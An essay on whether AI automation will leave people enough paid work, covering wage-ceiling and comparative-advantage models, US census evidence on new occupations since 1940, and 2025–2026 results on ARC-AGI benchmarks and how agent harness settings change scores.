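The model has no new tasks, since its list of steps never grows, but its formula can still be applied to them. In the earlier example with a lag of three years, people held 300 tasks out of 5,000, or 6 per cent, and their income depended on what they could charge. With σ at 0.5, their labour is not scarce until the economy has about 16 machines for every worker. They receive 7.5 per cent of income at 20 machines per worker, 29 per cent at 100, and 80 per cent at 1,000. If every task is essential and machines are plentiful, the few tasks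 that machines cannot yet do become extremely valuable.

Workers could therefore earn most of the national income with a lag of three years, but not with a lag of zero. The calculation is generous to workers because it assumes anyone can do any task and ignores the burden of learning new ones every few years. Even so, the difference between the weak version of the argument (a short lag) and the strong version (no lag) is much larger for wages than for the number of tasks.

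### A ceiling on wages

Pascual Restrepo built the race model with Acemoglu. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) he asks what happens after the race is over, and he makes two assumptions. The first is that AGI exists, by which he means that for every kind of work there is some finite amount of compute that can do it. The second is that the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

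work done = human labour + compute / α

where α is the number of units of compute needed to replace one person at that kind of work. It can be small for bookkeeping and enormous for therapy.

Restrepo's fixed list of kinds of work includes every task that anyone will ever invent, and his first assumption is that by some date AI can do each of them with a finite amount of compute. The model therefore cannot show that new tasks will fail to protect workers, because Restrepo assumes that they will. If new tasks kept arriving and AI needed a few years to learn each one, there would always be a few it could not yet do, and the arithmetic of scarce human tasks would apply to them.

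Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and doing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. If it stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price remains bounded. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature, judicial work and possibly academic economics as examples. His main result is that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people may still do some of it, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

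Suppose a logistics planner's job takes two units of compute, and a unit rents for $15,000 a year. No firm will pay the planner more than $30,000, because it could rent the compute instead. Her wage will not fall far below that either, because a firm that hired her for $25,000 would free compute worth $30,000, and other firms would bid for her. In supplementary work that only people still do, wages are below the cost of the compute that could do it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

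This is why wages can stay positive while the labour share tends to zero. Suppose all the human work in an economy is equivalent to 100 units of compute, and each unit produces $1,000 a year. Workers then earn $100,000 in total, however much machine compute there is. With 900 units of machine compute, that is 10 per cent of an income of $1 million. With 99,900 units, it is 0.1 per cent of an income of $100 million, and the income of compute owners has risen from $900,000 to $99.9 million.

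Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's machines. If total compute doubled every year, machines would take 16 to 23 years to catch up, and the labour share would still be one half at that point. Brain capacity is a crude stand-in for α, though. Korinek and Suh note that a sum that takes a computer one operation may take the brain the equivalent of billions, so pay for many kinds of work could reach its ceiling much sooner.

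If AGI also does science, wages do better, because discoveries make each unit of compute more productive and so raise the value of a worker who replaces a given number of units. Output still grows faster than wages, because it gains from both better technology and growing compute, so the labour share still goes to zero. Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion. When AI automates research in their model, wages recover from their collapse and then grow with technology.

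Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, which the proof takes to be their level in an economy where computers do no work. If wages fell lower, some workers could set up a separate zone without AGI, produce as people did before and earn their old wages. That starting economy is the first row of the table above, where the wage is 1.00, so the proof allows wages to rise to 1.46 and then fall back to 1.00. Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian raise this objection in their published *Discussion* (2025) of the paper. They consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

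How wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, firms automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. The automation lag is then the time until compute becomes cheap enough, and wages adjust gradually. If knowing how to automate is the limit, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, so the lag is the time AI needs to learn the task. Pay can then jump suddenly, and the scarcity premium on a profession's last human task disappears when that task is automated.

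### Comparative advantage guarantees a trade

A common reply is that people will always have work because they will always have a comparative advantage in something. The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, one gigaflop of compute (a billion operations a second) can provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour's appointment, while a human doctor provides $200 worth. The same gigaflop could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient. So the human keeps the medical job, even though the AI is five times better at it.

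The arrangement holds as long as compute is scarce. The human keeps the appointment while the gigaflop can earn more than $800 elsewhere, and loses it if compute becomes abundant enough to push the value of its next best use below $800. Smith replies that a society with more AI is also richer and wants more from it, so the value of AI's other uses keeps rising. Restrepo's model partly supports this. In it, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates, but levels off above zero. The value rises without limit only if technology also keeps improving.

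Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that AI will not displace people as engines displaced horses, because people and AI are not perfect substitutes. He calls two things perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, he writes, so horses had nothing to specialise in. An AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, so people could specialise in economics and let the AI write the software.

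His example also shows how little such an advantage can be worth. An hour of a human economist's time replaces half an hour of the AI's, so if the AI costs $40 an hour, no firm will pay the economist more than $20. If the AI's price falls to $1 an hour, the most a firm will pay her is 50 cents. Her comparative advantage in economics, which she keeps at either price, determines which job she should take, but the cost of compute limits what that job can pay.

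Besides comparative advantage, Tabarrok gives two reasons to expect higher wages. New technology and more capital should make people more productive, as tractors did for farmers but never for horses, and the owners of AI should spend much of their new income on things that people make. He concedes that higher wages "are not always and everywhere guaranteed", because AI could make the goods that people produce so abundant that prices fall faster than productivity rises. His worst case is a fairly expensive robot of roughly human ability, which would replace many workers without making society much richer.

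As with the horses and tractors, a comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living. Charles Dillon points out in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, even though the principle applies to them too. The 2026 essay *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there will be or who receives the gains.

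This objection defeats the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living wage, though Smith says he never made that claim. When he republished his essay two years later, he wrote that good jobs were possible rather than certain, and that they depended on limits that apply to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy or land is not, because people need those too. If data centres can outbid households for electricity, people may have a comparative advantage and still be unable to heat their homes. Smith proposes restricting how much energy and land data centres may use.

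### Scarce materials and slow compute

Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem as an objection to Restrepo. His results depend on compute and labour being the only scarce inputs, but other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, might limit growth whatever AGI can do. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that accounts for 10 per cent of production to their business-as-usual scenario, where wages would otherwise rise forever. With that resource included, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no scarcer than capital, even though machines still cannot do some steps. The fixed resource discourages investment, so there are never enough machines to keep labour scarce.

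Restrepo acknowledges the gap. His proof that workers cannot lose also fails here, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for land and minerals with the AGI economy around it. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and income from such resources would still rise. This is much less reassuring for workers who rent than for those who own land.

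Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain. But algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too, and after that more compute requires proportionally more spending. Thompson and colleagues also cite a low score on a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but that evidence is now out of date.

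They also cite research on computer vision, which estimates that for tasks machines can already do, employing people will remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. If that were typical, the automation lag would be long for reasons unrelated to how fast AI learns. But vision systems may be a poor guide to office work, where a firm can often use the same general model for many tasks and needs no cameras or machinery. In Restrepo's terms, slow growth in compute would keep the economy near the case of 100 human units and 900 machine units for a long time, with a small but not negligible labour share.

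### Work reserved for people

The ceiling on wages applies only if customers care about the result and not about who produced it. In sport, customers clearly do care who competes. Thompson and colleagues observe that sport gets its value from human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say how much compute would replace an athlete.

Restrepo expects people to stop preferring human providers once AI is good enough. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether you would still insist on a human. Some people surely would. His argument is stronger for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, than for a concert or a funeral, where people are partly paying for a person to be there.

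Law and custom can also reserve work for humans. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps human although machines could do it, with priests, judges and lawmakers as their examples. They show that enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and let wages continue to grow after full automation becomes possible. In effect, the automation lag for these tasks is infinite. But they give two reasons why these jobs might not stay human. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify keeping human judges. And as robots improve, customers may no longer be able to tell whether a person is serving them.

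Reserving work for people by law reduces economic output. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government in their baseline AGI scenario slowed automation to maximise wage growth. It would not need to intervene until year 14. After that, wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output, very little at first and eventually almost all of it. A government could also slow automation less than this, or allow full automation and share the proceeds through taxes. The model does not cover which of these policies voters would accept.

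The value of reserved work depends on what people buy as they get richer. Restrepo assumes that demand keeps the same proportions as the economy grows, but Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that it does not. Higher incomes shift spending towards health care, entertainment and education, all of which have employed many people. In the example where output reaches $100 million, suppose customers spend 20 per cent of it on services that only a person can provide, and most of that money goes on wages. Workers would then receive up to $20 million instead of $100,000, and the labour share would settle near 20 per cent.

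Thompson and colleagues add that people may want to do some work for its own sake, as an outlet for creativity or learning, so automating it would take away something they value. That gives people a reason to keep working, but it gives others little reason to pay them.

Even heavy spending on human services would not necessarily employ many people. Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in the complexity of the work they can do, automation may leave a shrinking group of superstars with ever higher pay while everyone else's wages collapse. Something similar could happen in reserved work, since a sports league or concert circuit can divide a great deal of money among a few hundred performers.

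## Historical evidence: new occupations since 1940

Models can't establish how quickly new tasks have appeared or how long people have kept them. The longest record relevant to either question is a list of job titles that US Census Bureau clerks use to classify people's answers.

### How a job title gets onto the list

The census asks people to describe their occupation in their own words. Coders look up each answer in the Alphabetical Index of Occupations and Industries, which lists about 35,000 occupational titles, and assign it to one of several hundred broader occupations. When coders keep meeting a title that fits nothing in the index, they report it to managers, who add it if they judge it common and distinct enough. The economist Jeffrey Lin showed in 2011 that comparing successive editions of the index reveals new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applied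 his idea to the editions from 1930 to 2018.

The researchers spent much of their effort discarding titles that were new only in their wording. They did not count "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already in the index. The titles they kept include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), fingernail technician (2000) and wind turbine technician (2010). Many, such as tattooer (1950) and drama therapist (2018), have little to do with machines and reflect changing tastes and incomes.

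New job titles enter the index some time after people start doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as inventor of aeroplanes in 1910, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. The first people in a job are too few for it to be listed, so a title's date of entry shows roughly when the job became common. Autor and colleagues checked this against digitised books and found that the typical new title entered the index in the decade when its use in print peaked, or in the decade before.

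### How much of today's work is new

Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that roughly 60 per cent of US workers in 2018 held job titles that had been added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. Because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, they followed Lin in assuming that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work.

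In their 2026 paper, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor and colleagues replaced this assumption with a direct count. They obtained the confidential answers of 18.4 million workers to the annual American Community Survey for 2011 and 2014 to 2023, and matched each worker's own description of their job to the closest title in the index. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers held titles added since 1970, compared with 32.8 per cent under Lin's method. In sales, Lin's method puts 45 per cent of workers in new titles, while the direct count finds 7 per cent. The two methods agree for technicians, and Lin's method gives too low a share in health services.

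If the 60 per cent figure were too high by the same proportion, the true share of work in titles added since 1940 would be about a third. That is probably too low. Employment in a new title grows gradually, so the even-spread assumption should work better for titles from the 1940s and 1950s than for recent ones. The direct count also treats doubtful matches as old work. Still, the claim that most of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 is less certain than it sounds. Many of the new titles also describe a speciality within an old trade, such as an electrician who installs solar panels, or a niche that grew large enough to be noticed.

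Comparisons between single decades are even less reliable. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used the data behind *New Frontiers* to calculate figures for each decade. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 per cent of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4 per cent of work in 2000. Lin's figures for those years were 8.2 and 4.4 per cent. The share of work in new titles therefore either tripled or fell by almost half, depending on which editions a researcher compares. Autor and colleagues think the Bureau put little effort into updating the 1990 edition, and they pool it with the 2000 one.

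The same problem affects the 1940s. The even-spread method assigns 26.7 per cent of work in 1950 to titles added during that decade, partly because the Bureau reorganised the index. Autor and colleagues found 4.9 per cent when they counted directly among workers they could trace from one census to the next.

Longer periods give steadier results. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers held job titles introduced in the previous two decades, or 3.6 per cent per decade. The recent figure of 18.3 per cent covers about five decades, or 3.7 per cent per decade. Autor and colleagues warn that employment in new titles does not grow in a straight line, so the match may be a coincidence. But the direct counts give no sign that people stopped moving into new kinds of work.

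### From the middle of the pay scale to the ends

Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles were spread across occupations in much the same way as existing jobs, with many in middle-paid production and clerical work. After 1980, most appeared in well-paid professional occupations and a smaller group in low-paid services. By the direct count, production and clerical jobs made up more than four in ten new-work jobs in 1950, while professional and managerial jobs made up more than four in ten in 2011–2023.

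The effect on workers depended on their education. For college graduates, new professional jobs made up for the missing middle-paid ones. For workers with no more than a high-school education, the new jobs were mostly low-paid ones in personal and health services, and much of this work paid less than the new work their parents had found.

To find out where new titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled what workers in an occupation do, as a 1976 patent for an "automatic mail processing apparatus" resembles the work of mail handlers. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the service of a nail technician. Occupations with 10 per cent more augmentation patents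 gained new titles about 1.8 per cent faster over a decade. Once the researchers took augmentation patents into account, automation patents made no clear difference. Demand also mattered, since new titles appeared more slowly in occupations that faced competition from Chinese imports.

The two kinds of patent are hard to separate in practice. Occupations with many patents of one kind tend to have many of the other, and a single patent can help one group of workers while replacing another. A patent for storing confidential information gives computer scientists more to do and billing clerks less. The history supports premise 1 of the argument, that new tasks keep appearing. But new human work followed technologies that improved or extended what an occupation could offer, and the next technology may not be of that kind.

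Autor and colleagues also found that automation patents reduced demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than before, while augmentation patents did not raise it any more than before. In their summary of *New Frontiers*, they suggest that automation "may be pulling ahead", but their patent measures are too coarse to settle whether it is.

### Did new tasks keep pace with automation?

New job titles are evidence of new work, but whether enough of it appeared depends on how much old work people lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated both the new work and the lost work from industry accounts, without counting job titles or machines.

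Acemoglu and Restrepo start with the wage bill per person, which is the total private employers pay their workers divided by the population. It grows when the economy grows. It also changes when output moves between industries that pay out different shares of their income in wages, or when that share changes within an industry. In their model, the share can change within an industry for only two reasons. The first is a change in wages relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise faster, and firms cannot easily substitute one for the other, workers get a larger share of the industry's income. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate this effect from wage and capital data and a published estimate of how easily firms make the substitution. The second reason is that tasks move between people and machines. They attribute the rest of the change within industries to this.

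Suppose furniture makers paid workers 60 per cent of their income five years ago and pay them 57 per cent now, but price changes alone would have raised the share to 61 per cent. The 4-point shortfall counts as displacement. If another industry's share rose by 2 points more than prices can explain, those 2 points count as reinstatement. Adding up these figures across all industries, weighted by size, gives the yearly rates for the economy.

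| Effect on the US wage bill per person, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth of the wage bill | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the four decades after the Second World War, new tasks created almost exactly as much demand for labour as automation removed. In the next three decades, they replaced only half of what automation removed. The shortfall of 0.35 per cent a year added up to a 10 per cent loss of labour demand. Faster displacement accounted for about two thirds of the worsening between the two periods, and slower creation of tasks for the other third. Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 per cent a year.

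New tasks have offset faster losses before. When horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread through American farming, workers' share of farm income fell from 33 per cent in 1850 to 17 per cent in 1870. Workers' share of income in industry rose from 47 to 55 per cent between 1850 and 1890, while industry was growing quickly. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no comparable offset after 1987.

The method's weakness is that it infers task changes from a remainder, which includes anything else that changes labour's share of an industry's income. If a few firms came to dominate an industry and raised their prices, its labour share would fall and the method would count this as displacement, even if no work had been automated. Moving work abroad has a similar effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked the remainder against independent data for 1987–2017 and found that it was lower in industries with more robots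 and more routine jobs, and higher in industries whose occupations had many new job titles. This is good evidence that much of the remainder comes from changes in tasks, although some of it may not.

They also assume that an industry either automates tasks or creates new ones in any five-year period. When it does both, they count only the difference, so the true rates of displacement and reinstatement are probably higher than those in the table.

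This makes it difficult to turn the rates into an automation lag. In the simplest version of the race model, machines that take over 0.48 per cent of people's work each year would need about 210 years to take over all of it, and at 0.70 per cent they would need about 140. Both estimates are far too long, because so much creation and displacement cancels out within industries and goes unmeasured. But if a similar proportion goes unmeasured in both periods, the lag became about a third shorter after 1987, long before language models existed.

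### Who gets new work, and what it pays

With the direct count, Autor and colleagues could compare people in new work with others in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than high-school graduates, a large gap when the average is 18.3 per cent. Age mattered less, as workers aged 55 to 64 were 0.8 points less likely to hold one than those under 30. Women were somewhat more likely than men to do new work, and Black and Hispanic workers somewhat less likely than white workers.

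People in new work earn about 17 per cent more than everyone else, mostly because new titles appear in better-paid occupations. Compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, they earn about 1.8 per cent more. That premium depends heavily on the age of the title, and also on whether the title came from a new technology. Autor and colleagues made that classification for 28,007 titles with a language model and checked a sample by hand.

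| Titles added | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 | +9.1 | +3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

*Pay premium in log points, measured in 2011–2023 against jobs that existed in 1970.*

The table compares different titles at the same moment, so the jobs of the 1970s may never have paid a premium. Autor and colleagues think this unlikely because the premium falls with age both for technology-linked titles and for the others, and it would be odd if the newest jobs happened to be better paid in both groups.

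The automation argument predicts a fading premium, but the premium would also fade without automation if more people learned the job. Autor and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the decline comes from falling demand for ageing skills and how much from a growing supply of people who have them. The survival of old titles is a little more informative. Millions of people still work under titles added decades ago, so a good deal of new work has stayed with people for a generation or more. But this evidence makes new work look more durable than it was, because the survey could not capture jobs that had vanished by 2011.

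The benefits of new occupations mostly went to people who were already well placed. Autor and colleagues traced 1.8 million workers between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Of those who held new job titles in 1940, 19 per cent held new titles in 1950, compared with 7 per cent of those who had been in older jobs. Some of the 19 per cent had moved to an even newer title. This fits Autor and Thompson's caution that the gains from new expertise rarely go to the people who lost their old work. They doubt, for example, that radiologists whose diagnostic skills AI surpasses will become AI researchers.

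During the Second World War the US government paid for large factories in counties that were not major manufacturing centres. By 1950 the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar ones, although there had been no difference in 1940. People who had worked there before the war were more likely than comparable workers elsewhere to move into new work. The 0.35-point difference is small next to an average share of 7 per cent, and the people who moved into new work had not necessarily lost jobs to machines. The episode shows that location and demand, as well as education, affect who gets new work.

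Displaced workers may also wait years for new jobs to appear. Esposito and Zhang, who work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI systems, compared industries that were more and less exposed to automation patents in the computer era. For each additional standard deviation of exposure (a measure of how much industries typically differ), firms founded before 1977 had cut jobs equal to about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment by 1982, while newer firms had added less than 1 per cent. By 1998 the newer firms had added about 6 per cent, though the margin of error is larger than the estimate itself. If the pattern is real, newer firms took more than a decade to add as many jobs as older firms had cut by 1982.

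### Telephone operators

In 1878, the telephone exchange created the new task of connecting callers by plugging cables into a switchboard. By the 1920s, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T then installed mechanical switches, and most local operators' jobs in each city disappeared within a decade. People had done the task for between forty and sixty years.

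Inventing the machine took very little of that time. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, and the first exchange to use one opened in Indiana the following year, but AT&T did not begin replacing its operators in earnest until about 1920. The automation lag therefore included roughly fourteen years when no machine could do the work and about three decades or more when one could but most exchanges had not bought it. An AI that learned new tasks at once would have removed the first period but only partly shortened the second, which depended on the price and reliability of the equipment and the cost of rebuilding exchanges.

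The job-loss figures that Autor and colleagues cite come from a 2024 study by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, which also looked at what happened to the women. Later generations of young women were as likely to have a job as earlier ones, because clerical and service work grew enough to absorb them. But ten years on, the telephone operators themselves were more likely than comparable women to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations.

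"Telephone operator" remained an occupation in the census long after machines had taken over most of the job's original work, because long-distance calls needed operators for decades after local calls no longer did.

### How long a technology goes on creating jobs

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, tried to describe the typical life of a new technology. According to the NBER digest *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), they identified 6,259 technologies in patents and Wikipedia, then searched 300 million job advertisements for work connected with each one. When a technology is new, 57 per cent of the related jobs require a college degree, compared with 34 per cent after 80 years. The number of related jobs peaks about 35 years after the technology first appears.

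They argue that graduates learn unfamiliar technologies more easily. Over time, technologies become standardised, training improves, and people without degrees can do the work. A worker using a computer in 1965 was probably a specialist, while one using a computer in 1995 was quite likely a receptionist. Graduates' ease with new technologies also helps explain why their pay advantage grew after 1980. Hassan and colleagues find that about 25 to 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, close to 250 a year in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In their model, this wave alone raises graduates' pay advantage by 32 per cent between 1980 and 2010.

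None of this measures the automation lag. A falling share of degree-holders shows work passing between groups of people, which isn't automation. The peak at 35 years is more relevant, but jobs can decline after it because machines take over the work, because a newer technology replaces the old one, or because the technology becomes so ordinary that employers stop mentioning it. The advertisements also cover little more than a decade, so the 80-year path comes from comparing old and new technologies rather than following a single technology throughout.

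The peak still makes it more plausible that machines took decades rather than years in the past to take over the work that came with a new technology, at least for technologies that gave people a lot of work. If they had usually done so within a few years, it would be hard to explain why related jobs were most numerous after 35 years.

The pace of invention is also a poor guide to the amount of new human work. New technologies appeared several times faster after 1987 than in the first decades after World War II, yet Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of reinstatement was lower for the later period. The two studies measure different things, and a technology can automate a great deal of work while creating a few new jobs. Still, a burst of invention from AI would not by itself show that people had more work to do.

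### Tasks that never had a job title

A list of job titles can hide large changes in the work. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two old occupations that kept their titles while computers transformed the jobs. Software took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, and between 1980 and 2018 their wages rose 39 per cent while their numbers fell 32 per cent. It took over the harder parts of inventory clerks' work, and their wages fell 13 per cent while their numbers grew 175 per cent.

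The index also records new jobs late, and the most recent edition these studies use is from 2018. Esposito and Zhang argue that statistics which record new work late will overstate displacement for years, because the losses show up first. The Bureau does not systematically remove obsolete titles, in case someone uses them again. Autor and colleagues therefore warn that the index cannot measure obsolescence, the information most useful for a history of the automation lag.

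The largest gap in the evidence concerns tasks that people never did in large numbers. Email created the task of sorting billions of messages a day into wanted and unwanted, and software has done nearly all of it. Online payment created the task of checking each purchase for fraud while the customer waits. Too few people ever did these tasks by hand for census coders to propose a job title. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure new machine tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention them in a footnote, with automated detection as the example, and then set them aside. In their industry accounts, such a task would appear as displacement because it raises the income that goes to machines, even though no worker lost anything.

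So the historical studies show how many new tasks went to people, but not how many new tasks there were. If machines immediately took on 5 of every 100 new tasks in the 1950s and 60 of every 100 today, the index could gain at most 95 titles per 100 new tasks then and 40 now. An economist who looked only at titles would conclude that the economy had become worse at creating new tasks, even if it created just as many. The weaker reinstatement after 1987 could mean that inventors came up with fewer new tasks, or that a larger share of new tasks went straight to machines. In the first case, AI might help by speeding up invention. In the second, the automation lag had already reached zero for a growing share of new tasks, and faster invention would mainly create more work for machines. Finding out which explanation is right would require a list of all new tasks, whether people or machines do them,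 and no statistical agency keeps one.

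## Experiments: how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks

Job titles and industry accounts show what happened after a new task appeared. In an experiment, researchers can observe learning directly by giving an AI system a problem it has never seen and counting the attempts it needs. Such experiments help test the argument's third premise, that one system can learn almost any task.

### Four ways to learn a task

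Suppose a city requires every apartment building to file a plan for keeping residents safe in a heatwave, and nobody has written such a plan before. An AI model could learn to write one from general training on text, by imitating recorded work, through graded practice, or on the spot.

Every language model starts with general training, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of human writing, so the main requirement is text. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *How to fully automate software engineering* that all the text that existed in 1980 would have been far too little to train GPT-4, however much computing power was available. The model's training text predates the city's rule but includes a great deal about insulation, frail tenants and fire-safety plans. If Korinek and Suh are right that new tasks only recombine old steps, that text covers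 most of what the plan requires.

A developer can then train the model to imitate professionals, using records of their work such as finished documents and the corrections that led to them. No such records exist for the heatwave plan until people have written some. This shortage underlies Kohler's argument that people get to do new tasks first.

Graded practice, which researchers call reinforcement learning, relies less on records. The model attempts the task many times in a training environment, a simulated workplace with a grading scheme, and the training reinforces whatever earned high marks. It is easy to grade whether a program passes its tests, but much harder to grade whether it will be easy to maintain or does what a customer with vague wishes had in mind. A grading scheme for the heatwave plan could check that the plan names a cool room and an emergency telephone number, but the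 city won't know whether the tenants are safe until the next heatwave. Human examples help here too, because a model that fails every attempt earns no marks to learn from. Erdil and colleagues therefore expect developers to begin with imitation and move on to practice.

Learning on the spot requires the least. The model reads the rule, an old fire-safety plan and the building manager's comments, and adjusts its draft without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. It needs roughly what a new employee would need, and most of that can be available on the first day of even a brand-new task. Whether AI can automate new work with almost no lag therefore depends on how well models learn this way.

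In May 2025 Erdil and colleagues thought that graded practice made models very good at the tasks they had practised but much weaker at unfamiliar ones. They blamed crude training environments. One common link to the office messaging service Slack, for example, did not let the model search old messages. They predicted that richer environments would eventually produce models that learn on the job as people do. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so the prediction suits its business, but some 2026 test results point the same way.

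### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs, to measure learning on the spot. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers does not help much. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 2 to 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle without training, and at least two solved it.

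OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the test. By October the best score was 16 per cent, while people averaged 62 per cent. Thompson and colleagues used these figures in their objections to Restrepo. They wrote that the cost of each attempt had grown more than a thousandfold for a small improvement, so AI might need many more such increases to overtake people at tasks like this one, which could greatly postpone AGI. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Thompson and colleagues' general point, that some kinds of work may need far more compute than others, does not depend on this example.

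Small systems also gained this skill. The foundation holds a yearly competition whose winning entries must run without an internet connection. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent to 91 per cent in a year.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring, which compares the number of moves an AI makes on each level with the number people made when they first played the game. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the people did. The test therefore measures how much experience a player needs to understand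 something new, which is close to the subject of the third premise.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Later scores depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between moves.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
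|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), while Faisal gives 81.2 per cent for December. ARC Prize lists the 97.7 per cent without naming the setup, but that figure is too high to come from the standard setup.

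### What the setup changes

The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this limited GPT-5.6 Sol's memory. After each move, the software deleted the model's private reasoning, including any plan not in its notes, and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. Each screen has 4,096 squares, so the record held about forty screens at most.

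The adapted setup keeps Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it grows too long, instead of cutting it off. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score, and the objection is right for ranking models. Even on the standard setup, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September, still a very large gain. The adapted score is more relevant to the question of jobs, because an employer will use whatever software gets a task done, just as she would let a new employee keep a notebook.

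ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that memory mattered a great deal. The foundation ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, but never fell below 96.7 per cent on the adapted one.

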